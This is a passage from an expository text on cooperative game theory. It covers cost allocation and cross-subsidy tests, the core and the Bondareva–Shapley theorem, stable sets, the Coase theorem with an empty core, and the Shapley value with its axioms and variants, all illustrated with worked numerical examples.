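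The average cost per town is 25 for P and Q alone and 46.7 for all three. If the towns were identical, this difference would rule out a stable single network. But P, Q and R can pay 25, 25 and 90. These payments cover the total cost of 140 and pass the stand-alone test for every town and pair.

The costs also determine how much room the towns have to negotiate. P and Q will pay at most 50 together, so R must pay at least 90. R will pay at most 100, so P and Q must pay at least 40 together. Because R and either near town can connect for 130, the other near town must pay at least 10. The stand-alone test permits R to pay either 90 or 100, but P and Q might object to 90 because they would get none of the saving of 10 from including R, and R might object just as reasonably to 100.

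### Who subsidizes whom

The equal charge makes P and Q subsidize R. Gerald Faulhaber precisely defined this kind of subsidy in the 1975 article *Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises*, which became a standard reference for regulators. His definition has two tests. According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, the stand-alone test shows whether a service is a source of subsidy, and the incremental cost test shows whether it receives one. The incremental cost test compares what the service's customers pay with the cost that serving them adds.

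Adding R to a network for P and Q raises the cost from 50 to 140, so R's incremental cost is 90. Under the equal charge, R pays 46.7, which is 43.3 too little. P and Q together pay 93.3, which is 43.3 more than their stand-alone cost of 50. The amounts match because the charges add up to the total cost. If a group S pays no more than its stand-alone cost C(S), everyone else must pay at least C(N) − C(S), the incremental cost of serving them. Passing the stand-alone test for every group is therefore the same as passing the incremental test for every group.

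A regulator has to check groups as well as individual customers. If P, Q and R pay 35, 35 and 70, each pays less than its own stand-alone cost, but P and Q together pay 70 when serving just the two of them would cost 50. *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (Faulhaber, 2005) looks back on thirty years in which people often misunderstood and misapplied the tests for cross-subsidy.

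The two tests can disagree when a firm makes a profit. If P, Q and R pay 30, 30 and 95, the total is 155 and the firm keeps 15. P and Q together pay 60, more than their stand-alone cost of 50, but R covers its incremental cost of 90. The excess that P and Q pay goes to the firm's owners, not to R. In a 2001 decision about Deutsche Post, the German postal company, the European Commission found a cross-subsidy only where one service failed to cover its incremental cost and another service or group of services earned more than its stand-alone cost. By that standard, these charges involve no cross-subsidy, even though P and Q have good reason to leave.

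Costs alone also don't show whether customers want the service at the price they would have to pay. Sharkey (1982), in *Suggestions for a Game-Theoretic Approach to Public Utility Pricing and Cost Allocation*, argues that a test for cross-subsidy must take demand into account. Suppose connection is worth only 80 to R. Including R adds 90 to the cost, so the three towns together lose 10 by connecting it, even though one network is the cheapest way to serve all three. R would pay at most 80, so P and Q would have to cover at least 10 of the added cost.

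An incremental cost rule can protect an inefficient firm. Baseman shows that a company with a legal monopoly in one market can sometimes take over a competitive market as well, even when producing both services together costs more than producing them separately. Suppose separate firms could supply the monopoly service for 100 and the competitive service for 50. The company instead builds equipment that costs 130 for the monopoly service and 30 more for the competitive one. It can charge 30 in the competitive market, which covers its incremental cost, and drive out a rival that needs 50. Customers in the monopoly market pay 130, and the total is 160 instead of 150. The price of 130 fails the stand-alone test, because those customers could have had their own service for 100.

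### Charges in a cooperative

The members of a cooperative are both its owners and its customers, so charges that drive some of them away can undo the savings it was set up to make. *The Cooperative as a Coalition* (1983) proposes treating many of a cooperative's decisions about costs and benefits as a cooperative game. *The Formation of Cooperatives* (Sexton, 1986) applies the core to a purchasing cooperative, whose members buy what they need together. It examines whether stable charges exist with one cooperative or several, and which financing methods can achieve them.

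The workshop's costs can illustrate both questions. Suppose farmers buy fertilizer together, and q tonnes cost 90 + 10q². Six farmers who need one tonne each should form two cooperatives of three, as the workshop members did. Four such farmers cannot share the costs of a single cooperative in a stable way. But if two farmers need two tonnes each, a single cooperative is stable, because each pays 125 at the average price of 62.5 per tonne, compared with 130 alone. Both groups need 4 tonnes in total, but the two farmers cannot form a smaller group that buys exactly 3 tonnes, the quantity with the lowest average price.

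Now suppose one farmer needs three tonnes and another needs one. Buying together costs 250, and buying separately costs 180 + 100 = 280. At the average price of 62.5 per tonne, the large farmer would pay 187.5, which is more than the 180 he would pay alone. The cooperative can keep both members by charging each a membership fee of 25 and a price of 50 per tonne. The large farmer then pays 175 instead of 180, and the small farmer pays 75 instead of 100.

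## The core: divisions that no group would reject

A coalition blocks a division when it can give all its members more than the division gives them, as A and B can at (40, 40, 40) in Game II. With transferable utility, a coalition can block exactly when its worth exceeds the total the division gives its members, because they can share the difference.

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. A division x is in the core if

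x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S,

where x(S) is the total that x pays to the members of S. The inequalities include those for single players, so every core division is individually rational. With costs in place of earnings, the inequalities reverse and become the stand-alone test.

Every core division is Pareto efficient. Its payoffs add up to v(N), so it distributes all the grand coalition's value, and the players cannot earn more in total by regrouping. If they split into AB and C, for example, they would earn v(AB) + v(C). A core division already pays A and B together at least v(AB) and pays C at least v(C), so v(N) must be at least as large as that sum. The same argument works for any other partition. However, an efficient division may not be in the core. In Game II, (40, 40, 40) is efficient, but A and B block it.

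### The core in Games I to IV

In Game II, A and B must get at least 90 of the 120, so C can get at most 30. A and C must get at least 70, so B can get at most 50. B and C must get at least 50, so A can get at most 70. The core is therefore every division of the 120 that gives A at most 70, B at most 50 and C at most 30. These divisions form a triangle with corners (70, 50, 0), (70, 20, 30) and (40, 50, 30). C can get anything from 0 to 30, and the core is no basis for choosing among these amounts.

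A player can get at most 120 minus what the other two could earn as a pair, which is the amount the player adds by joining them.

| Game | Maximum for A | Maximum for B | Maximum for C | Sum | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 90 | 70 | 50 | 210 | Many divisions, including (40, 40, 40) |
| II | 70 | 50 | 30 | 150 | Many divisions, but not (40, 40, 40) |
| III | 70 | 30 | 20 | 120 | Only (70, 30, 20) |
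| IV | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | Empty |

In Game III the three maximums add up to exactly 120, so each player must get their maximum. Game IV is the same except that B and C can earn 70 together instead of 50. That lowers A's maximum to 50, so any division of the 120 gives at least one player more than their maximum.

If they try (70, 30, 20) anyway, B and C leave and split their 70 as 40 and 30. A then offers B 45 and keeps 55. C offers A 60 and keeps 30. B, who now has nothing, offers C 32 and keeps 38. Each new deal gives both of its players more than they had before, and the bidding can go on indefinitely.

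### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Comparing maximums works for three players, but larger games need a more general test. Olga Bondareva found one in 1963, and Shapley found it independently in 1967. It uses a list of weights, one for each coalition, which Serrano interprets as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions they belong to. A coalition S operates for a share λ(S) of the time, and each of its members must give it that share. The weights are balanced if every player's shares add up to 1:

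sum of λ(S) over all coalitions S that contain i = 1, for every player i.

If each coalition S earns λ(S)v(S) by operating for a share λ(S) of the time, the schedule earns the sum of these amounts. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is non-empty if and only if no balanced schedule earns more than v(N).

In Game IV, each pair can operate for half the time. A spends half the time with B and half with C, and the other two divide their time in the same way. The schedule earns

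½ × (100 + 90 + 70) = 130,

which is more than 120, so the core is empty. The same schedule earns 75 in Game I, 105 in Game II and exactly 120 in Game III.

The theorem follows from linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing or minimizing a sum subject to linear constraints. The starting point is the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition:

minimize x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S.

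The grand coalition is one of the coalitions, so the smallest total payment that satisfies every coalition is at least v(N). If it equals v(N), the payments that achieve it are a core division. If it is larger, satisfying every coalition would take more than the players have, so the core is empty.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual is

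maximize the sum of λ(S)v(S), subject to the balance condition and λ(S) ≥ 0.

Finding the smallest total that satisfies every coalition is a linear program, and its dual is to find the balanced schedule that earns the most. The two problems have the same optimal value, so the core is non-empty exactly when the most that any balanced schedule can earn is v(N).

Both problems are easy to solve for Game IV. Payments of 60, 40 and 30 give every pair exactly its worth and add up to 130. No smaller total can give every pair its worth, because the half-time schedule earns 130. The players are 10 short of this total, which gives a first idea of how far the game is from stability.

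One half of the theorem can be proved without duality. If x is in the core, each coalition's worth is at most the total x gives its members. When these inequalities are multiplied by the weights and added, each player's payoff is counted exactly once, because each player's weights sum to 1. The schedule therefore earns at most v(N). The proof of the harder half, that a core division exists whenever no schedule earns more than v(N), uses duality.

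The pairs don't have to be able to work half-time, because the half-time schedule is just a way of adding up the inequalities. The three taxi passengers fail the same test. So do the four workshop members, since a weight of ⅓ on each group of three gives a cost of 4 × 180 / 3 = 240, less than the 250 that one workshop costs.

Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, describe balanced collections of coalitions as generalized partitions. In an ordinary partition, every weight is 1. With four players, the coalitions 12, 13, 14 and 234 do not form a partition, but weights of ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔ balance them. Many of the theorem's conditions are redundant. In a superadditive game with three players, for example, only the half-time schedule needs checking.

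### Why pooled resources always have a core division

In a linear production game, each player owns some resources, and a coalition's worth is the most its members can earn by turning their pooled resources into goods that sell at fixed prices. *On the core of linear production games* (Owen, 1975) showed that such a game always has a core division, and that paying each player for their resources at the resources' dual prices gives one. A resource's dual price is the amount per unit that a little more of it would add to the grand coalition's earnings.

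Suppose A owns 6 planks, while B and C can each work 3 days. A table takes 2 planks and 1 day and sells for 80. A chair takes 1 plank and 2 days and sells for 70. All three together can make two tables and two chairs, for 300. A and one worker can make three tables, for 240. B and C have no planks and earn nothing without A.

The dual prices are 30 for a plank and 20 for a day. At these prices, the resources in a table cost 2 × 30 + 20 = 80 and those in a chair cost 30 + 2 × 20 = 70, which match their selling prices. Paying each player for their resources gives A 180 and each worker 60, for a total of 300.

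No coalition can block this division. At the dual prices, goods never sell for more than the value of the resources used to make them, so a coalition cannot earn more than the value of what its members own. The division already pays them that much. The argument works for any number of players and goods, but it assumes that output can vary continuously. It therefore doesn't guarantee such a division for the taxi passengers, who cannot hire half a taxi.

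Dual prices usually give only part of the core. In the example, B and C can get at most 60 each, so the core also contains (300, 0, 0). Suppose a second plank owner and two more workers join, with the same resources as the first three. If one owner were getting 300 and the four workers nothing, those five would block, because together they could make six chairs for 420. The only core division of the larger game pays each owner 180 and each worker 60. *On the Core and Dual Set of Linear Programming Games* gives the exact condition under which a finite number of copies of the players reduces the core to the dual payments.

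Shapley and Shubik extend the price argument to markets in which people trade goods and money. They assume that goods are divisible and that a trader values the average of two bundles at no less than the average of their separate values. Every such market has a core, and so does the market that any group of its traders would form alone. Conversely, any game with this property can arise from a market.

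A game can have a core without having this property. In Shapley and Shubik's example, any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 1, but player 4 and a single partner earn nothing. Any three of the four players can also earn 1, and all four together can earn 2. Paying each player ½ is stable. If player 4 leaves, the other three have only 1 to share and any two of them can take all of it, so no division is stable.

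### Games without side payments, and competitive markets

Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that a version of the balance condition still guarantees a non-empty core when members can't transfer payoffs. The condition is that the grand coalition can achieve any payoff list that every coalition in some balanced collection could achieve for its own members. This is sufficient but not necessary, whereas the condition for games with transfers is both.

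*On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (Shapley, 1972) gives another proof and shows why an economy with exchange and production meets the condition. Each person can take a weighted average of the goods they would get in the coalitions, using the balancing weights. The total is feasible because each person's resources count exactly once. If people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, nobody is worse off than in the worst of those coalitions.

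The core also helps to explain market prices. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the best goods they can afford at the going prices, and supply equals demand. Gérard Debreu and Scarf showed in 1963 that every such outcome is in the core. They also showed that, if the economy is copied often enough, some coalition can block any other outcome, as the five chair makers did. As Serrano explains, the usual theory of competition has no account of who sets the prices. Under the conditions of Debreu and Scarf's theorem, free bargaining among many people leads to the same outcomes without anyone setting prices.

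### From "outside the core" to "will break up"

It is tempting to conclude that a group will break up if its division is outside the core. For A and B to leave at (40, 40, 40) in Game II, however, several things must be true:

- They know that they can earn 90 as a pair.
- They can get together freely.
- They can hold each other to a new agreement, although their agreement with C doesn't hold them.
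- They don't expect further offers to take away what they gain.

The numbers also assume that C can't reduce the pair's earnings after they leave.

The core assumes that players know what each coalition could earn. If A and B think they could earn only 75 as a pair, they will stay at (40, 40, 40). If they wrongly think they could earn 110, they may abandon (50, 40, 30), which is in the core. A partial solution is to define a coalition's worth by what it can do with the information its members have. Flåm and Koutsougeras (2005) study production games in which players know different things and contracts must respect those differences. Under standard assumptions, they find core divisions that reward players for knowledge as well as for material resources. This approach covers players who know less than others, but not players who are wrong about what they could earn.

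**Free grouping.** Twenty players can form more than a million coalitions, and the members of a coalition that could gain may never meet. Laws, distance or dislike may also keep them apart. The theorist can allow for this by dropping the inequalities for coalitions that cannot form. If B and C refuse to deal with each other in Game IV, (70, 30, 20) becomes stable. The core therefore depends on which coalitions can form, and anyone applying it to a real group has to find that out.

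The core also has some support when players can bargain freely. Serrano describes a model by Motty Perry and Philip Reny (1994) in which anyone may propose a coalition and a division at any moment. If the game and all its smaller versions have cores, a class of self-enforcing bargaining outcomes coincides with the core.

**Binding agreements.** The core is usually understood as a test of a proposal before anyone signs it. A and B should refuse to sign a binding contract for (40, 40, 40), which is outside the core, because the two of them could sign a better contract with each other. If they have already signed, they can't leave. For an existing group, the test applies when the contract expires, or at any time if members can leave without penalty.

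After A and B leave, C can outbid B for A's partnership, leaving B with nothing. If B expects this, B may prefer to keep the original 40. The members of a blocking coalition could therefore gain immediately, but they may not remain better off after the others respond. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's main solution to cooperative games was also the first attempt to deal with this problem.

### Stable sets

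One division dominates another if some coalition can obtain its share of the first without help and all its members prefer that share to what they get in the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for a set of divisions in which no division dominates another (internal stability) and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it (external stability). They called such a set a "standard of behavior".

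Suppose any two of three players can take 120, and all three together also get 120. The core is empty, but the divisions (60, 60, 0), (60, 0, 60) and (0, 60, 60) form a stable set, which amounts to a custom that two allies share equally. If A and B have 60 each, C could tempt A by offering 70 and keeping 50. B and C could then return to the custom by taking 60 each, leaving A with nothing. If A expects this, A has a reason to refuse the 70.

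The same game has other stable sets. In one, C always gets 10 while A and B may split the remaining 110 in any way. The theory doesn't explain why a society would adopt one custom rather than another.

No division dominates a core division, so every stable set must contain the whole core. Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the core is the only stable set in a convex game, where a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. But some games have no stable set, including a ten-player game with a core that William Lucas found in the 1960s. Shapley and Shubik then constructed a market with ten traders that also has a core but no stable set, yet looks like an ordinary market.

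Stable sets can be more useful when the core is empty. Karmokar and Mishra (2026), in *von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems*, consider firms that hire teams of workers. The core can be empty if workers are much more productive together than separately. Suppose firm 1 can earn 100 with workers A and B, firm 2 can earn 90 with A and C, and firm 3 can earn 70 with B and C. Any other team would make a loss. The efficient arrangement is for firm 1 to hire A and B. To keep them, it must pay A at least 90 and B at least 70, but it has only 100, so the core is empty.

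Karmokar and Mishra prove that a stable set exists if there is only one efficient way to assign workers to firms. This set consists of every division of the earnings under that assignment in which nobody gets less than zero. These divisions do not dominate each other, because a firm and its existing team can't all gain by redividing the same money. Under any inefficient assignment, a firm can make an offer that leads back to the efficient one. For instance, if firm 2 lures A away with 85, firm 1 can offer A 88 and B 10 and keep 2.

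Two assignments would be exactly equally good only by coincidence, so the result covers nearly all cases. When ties do occur, a stable set may not exist or may contain inefficient outcomes. In the example, the stable set has A and B working for firm 1 but allows any division of the 100, so it does not determine wages.

Stable sets also only partly answer the worry about further deviations, because domination still compares one division with the next. Karmokar and Mishra describe their version as myopic and leave farsighted players, who look ahead through a sequence of moves, to future work.

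*A characterization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set in matching markets* (Lucero Quevedo, Manasero and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which each firm hires at most one worker and no money changes hands. The core of such a market is never empty, and at most three well-chosen deviations lead to it from any assignment that everyone prefers to being unmatched. The players might choose other deviations, however. In Game IV, no sequence of deviations can reach the core because the core is empty.

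### Does an empty core defeat the Coase theorem?

According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, and the same one whoever has the legal rights at the start. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen challenged this in 1981 with an example of two factories, A and B, whose smoke harms a laundry, C. The firms' profits are:

| Firms that cooperate | Joint profit |
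|---|---|
| A alone | 3,000 |
| B alone | 8,000 |
| C alone | 24,000 |
| A and B | 15,000 |
| A and C | 31,000 |
| B and C | 36,000 |
| A, B and C | 40,000 |

The total is highest when both factories close. If the factories are liable for the damage from their smoke, this outcome is stable. The smoke costs the laundry 16,000, and the factories can earn only 15,000 between them, so they can't afford to pay for the right to continue. The laundry earns 40,000 and the factories earn nothing.

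If the factories are not liable, the core is empty. Satisfying every pair of firms would take at least 41,000, half the sum of the pairs' profits, but the three firms together make only 40,000. Suppose they agree on 4,750 for A, 9,750 for B and 25,500 for C. B and C together receive 35,250 and can make 36,000 by dropping A. A can then win over one of them with a better offer, and any new agreement can be broken in the same way. According to Vind (1992) in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, Aivazian and Callen concluded that nobody can prove the Coase theorem when the core is empty.

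Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, a reply published alongside their article, accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He worked out what would happen if pairs of firms kept making new contracts in a fixed order and split each gain equally. After a few rounds, the firms' average profits settled down:

| Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operation | 3,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 35,000 |
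| Endless two-firm contracts, on average | 4,333 | 9,333 | 25,333 | 39,000 |
| Factories close | 4,750 | 9,750 | 25,500 | 40,000 |

All three firms do better under the original agreement than in the cycle, so firms that foresee the cycle have a reason to stay. The exact averages depend on the order of the contracts and on how the firms split each gain. Coase argued that C could find payments that left everyone better off whatever the order and the split.

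He put more weight on the contracts, which in Aivazian and Callen's example last only as long as the parties want them to. Real contracts usually carry penalties. A and B could agree to pay 10,000 per period if they reopened, and C could agree to pay 20,000 to the excluded firm if C made a separate deal with the other, so that nobody would gain by leaving.

Penalties prevent a signed agreement from unravelling, but B and C could use them too. They could sign a binding contract for 36,000 before A could bargain, leaving total profits at 39,000. All three could still gain by replacing it with a wider contract that shared the extra 1,000. Binding contracts therefore let the firms reach the efficient outcome, though each would want to be in the first pair to sign, and that contest could delay agreement. The example refutes a version of the theorem in which any group can always walk away, but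 not one in which people can commit themselves.

Coase also objected that a world without bargaining costs is useful only as a step towards studying the real one. In 2003 Aivazian and Callen replied that bargaining costs can make an empty core more likely. Take Game III, where the core is a single division, and suppose agreement costs a pair 4 and all three players 9. The grand coalition then has 111 left, which is less than half the sum of the pairs' worths, (240 − 12) / 2 = 114, so the core becomes empty. But if any agreement costs 1 regardless of its size, the grand coalition has 119 left, half the pairs' sum is 118.5, and the core grows. The effect depends on how quickly the cost rises as more people take part.

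Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, add the cost of a bad reputation. A firm that keeps breaking agreements will find it harder to get others to sign new ones. They show that a high enough reputation cost makes the agreement among all three firms stable, even with the bargaining costs that Aivazian and Callen assumed. Their result applies only to this example, and they concede that the firms may never reach the efficient agreement.

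## The Shapley value: payment by average contribution

In the core of Game II, C can receive anything from 0 to 30, but the Shapley value assigns each player a single amount. That amount is the average of the player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could join the coalition.

Suppose the three firms walk into a room one at a time, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the worth of the group inside. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, then A adds nothing, B raises the worth from 0 to 90, and C raises it from 90 to 120. C would do better to arrive before B, because A and C are worth 70 together. The Shapley value gives all six orders equal weight:

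| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The contributions in each row add up to 120, so the averages do too.

In general, player i's Shapley value is

φᵢ(v) = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

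Here |S| is the number of players in S, which may be empty, and n! is the number of ways to order n players. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. A arrives first in a third of the orders, after B alone in a sixth, after C alone in a sixth, and last in a third, so A gets

0/3 + 90/6 + 70/6 + 70/3 = 50.

Ten players can join in 3,628,800 orders, but each player has only 512 different groups to join, so the formula saves a lot of work.

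### Votes in a parliament

Serrano applies the Shapley value to a parliament with 100 seats, in which 51 votes pass a law. A coalition with a majority is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. A party's value is the share of arrival orders in which it turns a minority into a majority by joining.

Suppose one party has 35 seats and five parties have 13 each. The large party needs two small ones, and four small parties can do without it. If the large party arrives first or second, the group still lacks a majority. If it arrives fifth or sixth, the group already has one. It makes the difference only when it arrives third or fourth, so its value is 2/6, or 1/3. The small parties share the remaining 2/3 equally and get 2/15 each. These figures are close to the parties' shares of the seats, but Serrano's other examples are not:

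| Seats | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| One party with 90, five with 2 | 1 for the large party, 0 for the others |
| One party with 35, five with 13 | 1/3 for the large party, 2/15 for each of the others |
| Two parties with 48, four with 1 | 3/10 for each large party, 1/10 for each of the others |
| Two parties with 46, one with 5, three with 1 | 1/3 for each of the first three, 0 for the others |

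In the last parliament, any two of the three largest parties have a majority, and none of them can form a majority with the single-seat parties alone, so the party with 5 seats is as powerful as a party with 46. In the third parliament, a party with one seat gets a tenth of the total because the two large parties compete for its vote.

### Four axioms that leave one answer

Averaging over orders is easy to understand, but it isn't obvious why a fair division should work that way. Shapley started from conditions that a fair rule might satisfy and showed that only one rule satisfies them all. The usual list has four:

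- **Efficiency.** The payoffs add up to v(N). (The name is misleading if the players could earn more by splitting up.)
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same payoff.
- **Additivity.** A player's payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's payoffs in each.
- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

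Shapley's original list had three axioms, one of which combined efficiency with the null-player condition (*Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

The proof uses unanimity games. In the unanimity game of a coalition S, a group earns 1 if it includes every member of S and nothing otherwise. Players outside S add nothing, so they get 0 by the null-player axiom. The members of S are interchangeable, so they get equal payoffs by symmetry. These payoffs must add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets 1/|S|.

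Every game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by some number. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) explains how to find these numbers, which the economist John Harsanyi called dividends. A coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In Game II, single players have dividends of 0, and the pairs have dividends of 90, 70 and 50. ABC is worth 120, so its dividend is 120 − (90 + 70 + 50) = −90. It is negative because the three pairs would earn 210 in total if they could all work full-time, but a player can't work full-time in two pairs at once.

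By additivity, the players can divide each piece separately and add up the results:

| Piece | Amount | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 90 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| AC | 70 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| BC | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| ABC | −90 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Total | 120 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The axioms determine every entry, so no other division of Game II satisfies them. The same procedure works for any game with finitely many players. The average over orders satisfies all four axioms, so it must be the only rule that does.

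### Young's theorem

None of the four axioms mentions the order in which players join, and only the null-player axiom suggests that marginal contributions matter. The economist Peyton Young instead assumed that they matter and dropped additivity. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), a working paper that led to a well-known 1985 article, proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule under which a player's payoff is lower in one game than in another only if at least one of the player's marginal contributions is lower too.

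The proof needs only a weaker condition, marginality, which requires a player's payoff to depend solely on their own marginal contributions. Suppose A can earn 20 alone, B can earn nothing alone, and together they can earn 50. B adds 0 by arriving first and 30 by arriving second. In a second game, neither can earn anything alone and together they can earn 30. B's contributions are still 0 and 30, so by marginality B must get the same payoff in both games. The second game is symmetric, so each player gets 15. B therefore also gets 15 in the first game, and A gets the remaining 35.

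Young extends this kind of comparison to more players, starting with symmetric games and adding pieces one at a time. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, explains why the null-player axiom follows. A null player has the same contributions as in a game where every coalition is worth 0. Symmetry and efficiency require that everyone get 0 in that game, so the null player gets 0 too. Hart finds it more surprising that additivity also follows.

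Marginality is also a strong assumption. In the example, B would still get 15 if A could earn 2,000 alone, as long as B still added 30. Someone who thinks a rich partner should take less of the joint gain, or that a partner who brings more should take a larger share of it, will reject marginality.

### Balanced contributions

The Shapley value also has a property called balanced contributions, which means that any two players would each lose the same amount if the other left. This assumes that the remaining players also divide their earnings by the Shapley value.

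In Game II, A gets 50 and B gets 40. If B left, A and C would share 70 equally, so A would get 35 and lose 15. If A left, B and C would share 50 equally, so B would get 25 and also lose 15. The balance can involve gains too. If C left, B would get half of 90, a gain of 5. If B left, C would get half of 70, also a gain of 5.

The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1980 that balanced contributions and efficiency are enough to determine the Shapley value. If A, B and C receive a, b and c in Game II, the condition for A and B is a − 35 = b − 25, and the condition for A and C is a − 45 = c − 25. B therefore gets 10 less than A, and C gets 20 less than A. Since the three payoffs add up to 120, they are 50, 40 and 30.

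Hart describes a related shortcut that he and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1989. It assigns each group a single number, its potential, and pays each player the amount by which the potential would fall if that player left. These payments have to add up to the group's worth. In Game II, a single player has a potential of 0 and each pair has a potential of half its worth, which is 45 for AB, 35 for AC and 25 for BC. The potential P of all three must satisfy

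(P − 25) + (P − 35) + (P − 45) = 120,

so P is 75, and the three terms are the payoffs 50, 40 and 30. The balance also becomes easy to see. The effect of B's leaving on A's payment depends on the potentials of the same four groups as the effect of A's leaving on B's, and in the same way.

### Does fairness require additivity?

Serrano considers additivity the axiom with the least moral content and describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. People who object to a division rarely complain that a player's shares in two unrelated games don't sum to that player's share in the combined game.

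Additivity has a practical use. If three firms run two projects together, it ensures that each firm gets the same total whether they keep one set of accounts or two, so no firm can gain by arguing about the bookkeeping. Hart offers another interpretation. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two games the players face. Before the toss, a player can expect the average of what the two games would bring, so a rule that evaluates the player's prospects should give that average. The argument works best for players who care about their average payoff and not about risk.

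The axiom also doesn't have to cover every game. Abraham Neyman proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) that the axioms already determine the value if they apply only to the game in question, the smaller games among its players, and the sums and differences of these. The three firms therefore don't need to consider unrelated games, such as dividing a cornfield. Anyone who accepts marginality can drop additivity altogether, by Young's theorem.

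### Players who differ in ways the worths omit

The symmetry axiom requires that two players who make the same contributions receive the same payoff, even if one represents a city of a million people and the other a village. Weighted Shapley values drop this axiom and divide each dividend in proportion to fixed weights instead of equally. If A has a weight of 2 in Game II and B and C have weights of 1, A gets two thirds of the AB and AC dividends and half of the ABC dividend. The payoffs to A, B and C are then about (61.7, 32.5, 25.8). The weights can represent population, investment or bargaining skill, but the players have to agree on them, since they can't be derived from the worths of the coalitions.

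Equal treatment can also be impossible. If two players together earn one committee seat, only one of them can have it. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that additivity makes the inequality worse, because if the players earn two seats instead of one, whoever got the first must also get the second. They therefore drop both axioms for indivisible goods and require each player's payoff to be the Shapley value rounded up or down.

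Rounding Shapley values to whole seats can deprive a group of a seat it earned. In one example from Czarnecki and colleagues, three players jointly earn two seats and two other players jointly earn one. The Shapley values are 2/3 for each of the first three and 1/2 for each of the others. Giving a seat to each of the three players with the highest values would leave the pair with none. Czarnecki and colleagues instead assign one seat at a time and recalculate what the remaining players can claim, which gives two seats to the group of three and one to the pair.

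### A share for someone who adds nothing

The null-player axiom seems reasonable if the players are firms that chose whether to invest. It is harsher if someone can't contribute because of illness, or because of how the other players' resources happen to fit together. For example, the three single-seat parties in Serrano's last parliament get nothing, although people voted for them.

A common compromise mixes the Shapley value with equal division. If equal division has a weight of one quarter, the payoffs in Game II are

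¾ × (50, 40, 30) + ¼ × (40, 40, 40) = (47.5, 40, 32.5).

Suppose instead that A and B can earn 120 without C, and C adds nothing. The Shapley value gives (60, 60, 0), while the mixture gives (55, 55, 10). A and B could keep the whole 120 by leaving, so the compromise may not last unless they want to support C or some rule obliges them to.

The weight on equality is usually a moral choice. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (Lim, 2026) instead derives it from the players' willingness to join. In this scheme, each newcomer receives a payment on joining, and the existing members equally share the rest of what the newcomer adds. Lim looks for the payments closest to full marginal contributions under which nobody prefers to join later. For the market with two right gloves and one left glove, this gives a weight of ¾ to the Shapley value and ¼ to equal division. If no payment may be negative,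 the weight on the Shapley value falls to 13/23. The scheme can also give something to a player who adds nothing, at the expense of a pair that produces everything.

### Are all orders equally relevant?

In some of the six orders in Game II, A and C join first. If A and C can't communicate without B, it seems odd to count what they would earn together. The same worry applies to parliaments, where a far-left party and a far-right party may never vote together.

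One reply is that the orders are only a way of calculating, since the axioms don't involve them and players don't have to join in a random order. But the axioms take the worths as given, so if A and C can't work as a pair, v(AC) shouldn't be 70. In 1977, Myerson proposed correcting the worths by using a network of who can deal with whom. A coalition then earns only the total of what its connected parts can earn separately. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this corrected game.

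Suppose the network in Game II links A to B and B to C, but not A to C. The pair AC is then worth 0, and the other worths stay the same.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can deal with everyone | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| A and C can deal only through B | 38⅓ | 63⅓ | 18⅓ |
| Only A and B can deal with each other | 45 | 45 | 0 |

B gains 23⅓ from being the go-between. If B and C then break off relations, each loses 18⅓. Under the Myerson value, cutting a link always lowers the payoffs of the two players it connects by the same amount. This is similar to balanced contributions, which requires that each of two players lose the same amount if the other leaves.

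Actually paying players their marginal contributions as they join creates another problem, which Lim examines. Suppose three players earn 120 together and nothing in any smaller group. The first two to join get nothing and the third gets everything, so everyone would rather wait. Lim considers players who have committed to joining eventually but may let someone else go first. In a convex game, where a player's contribution never falls as the coalition grows, payment on entry removes the incentive to wait only if each player's contribution is the same whenever they join.

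The final division is still (40, 40, 40). If the players wait until all three have joined and then take 40 each, nobody gains by joining late. Lim proves that a suitable series of payments exists for any division of v(N), provided that payments can be negative. So a fair total doesn't guarantee that people will join promptly, but changing when they are paid can solve the problem.

### Bargaining that leads to the value

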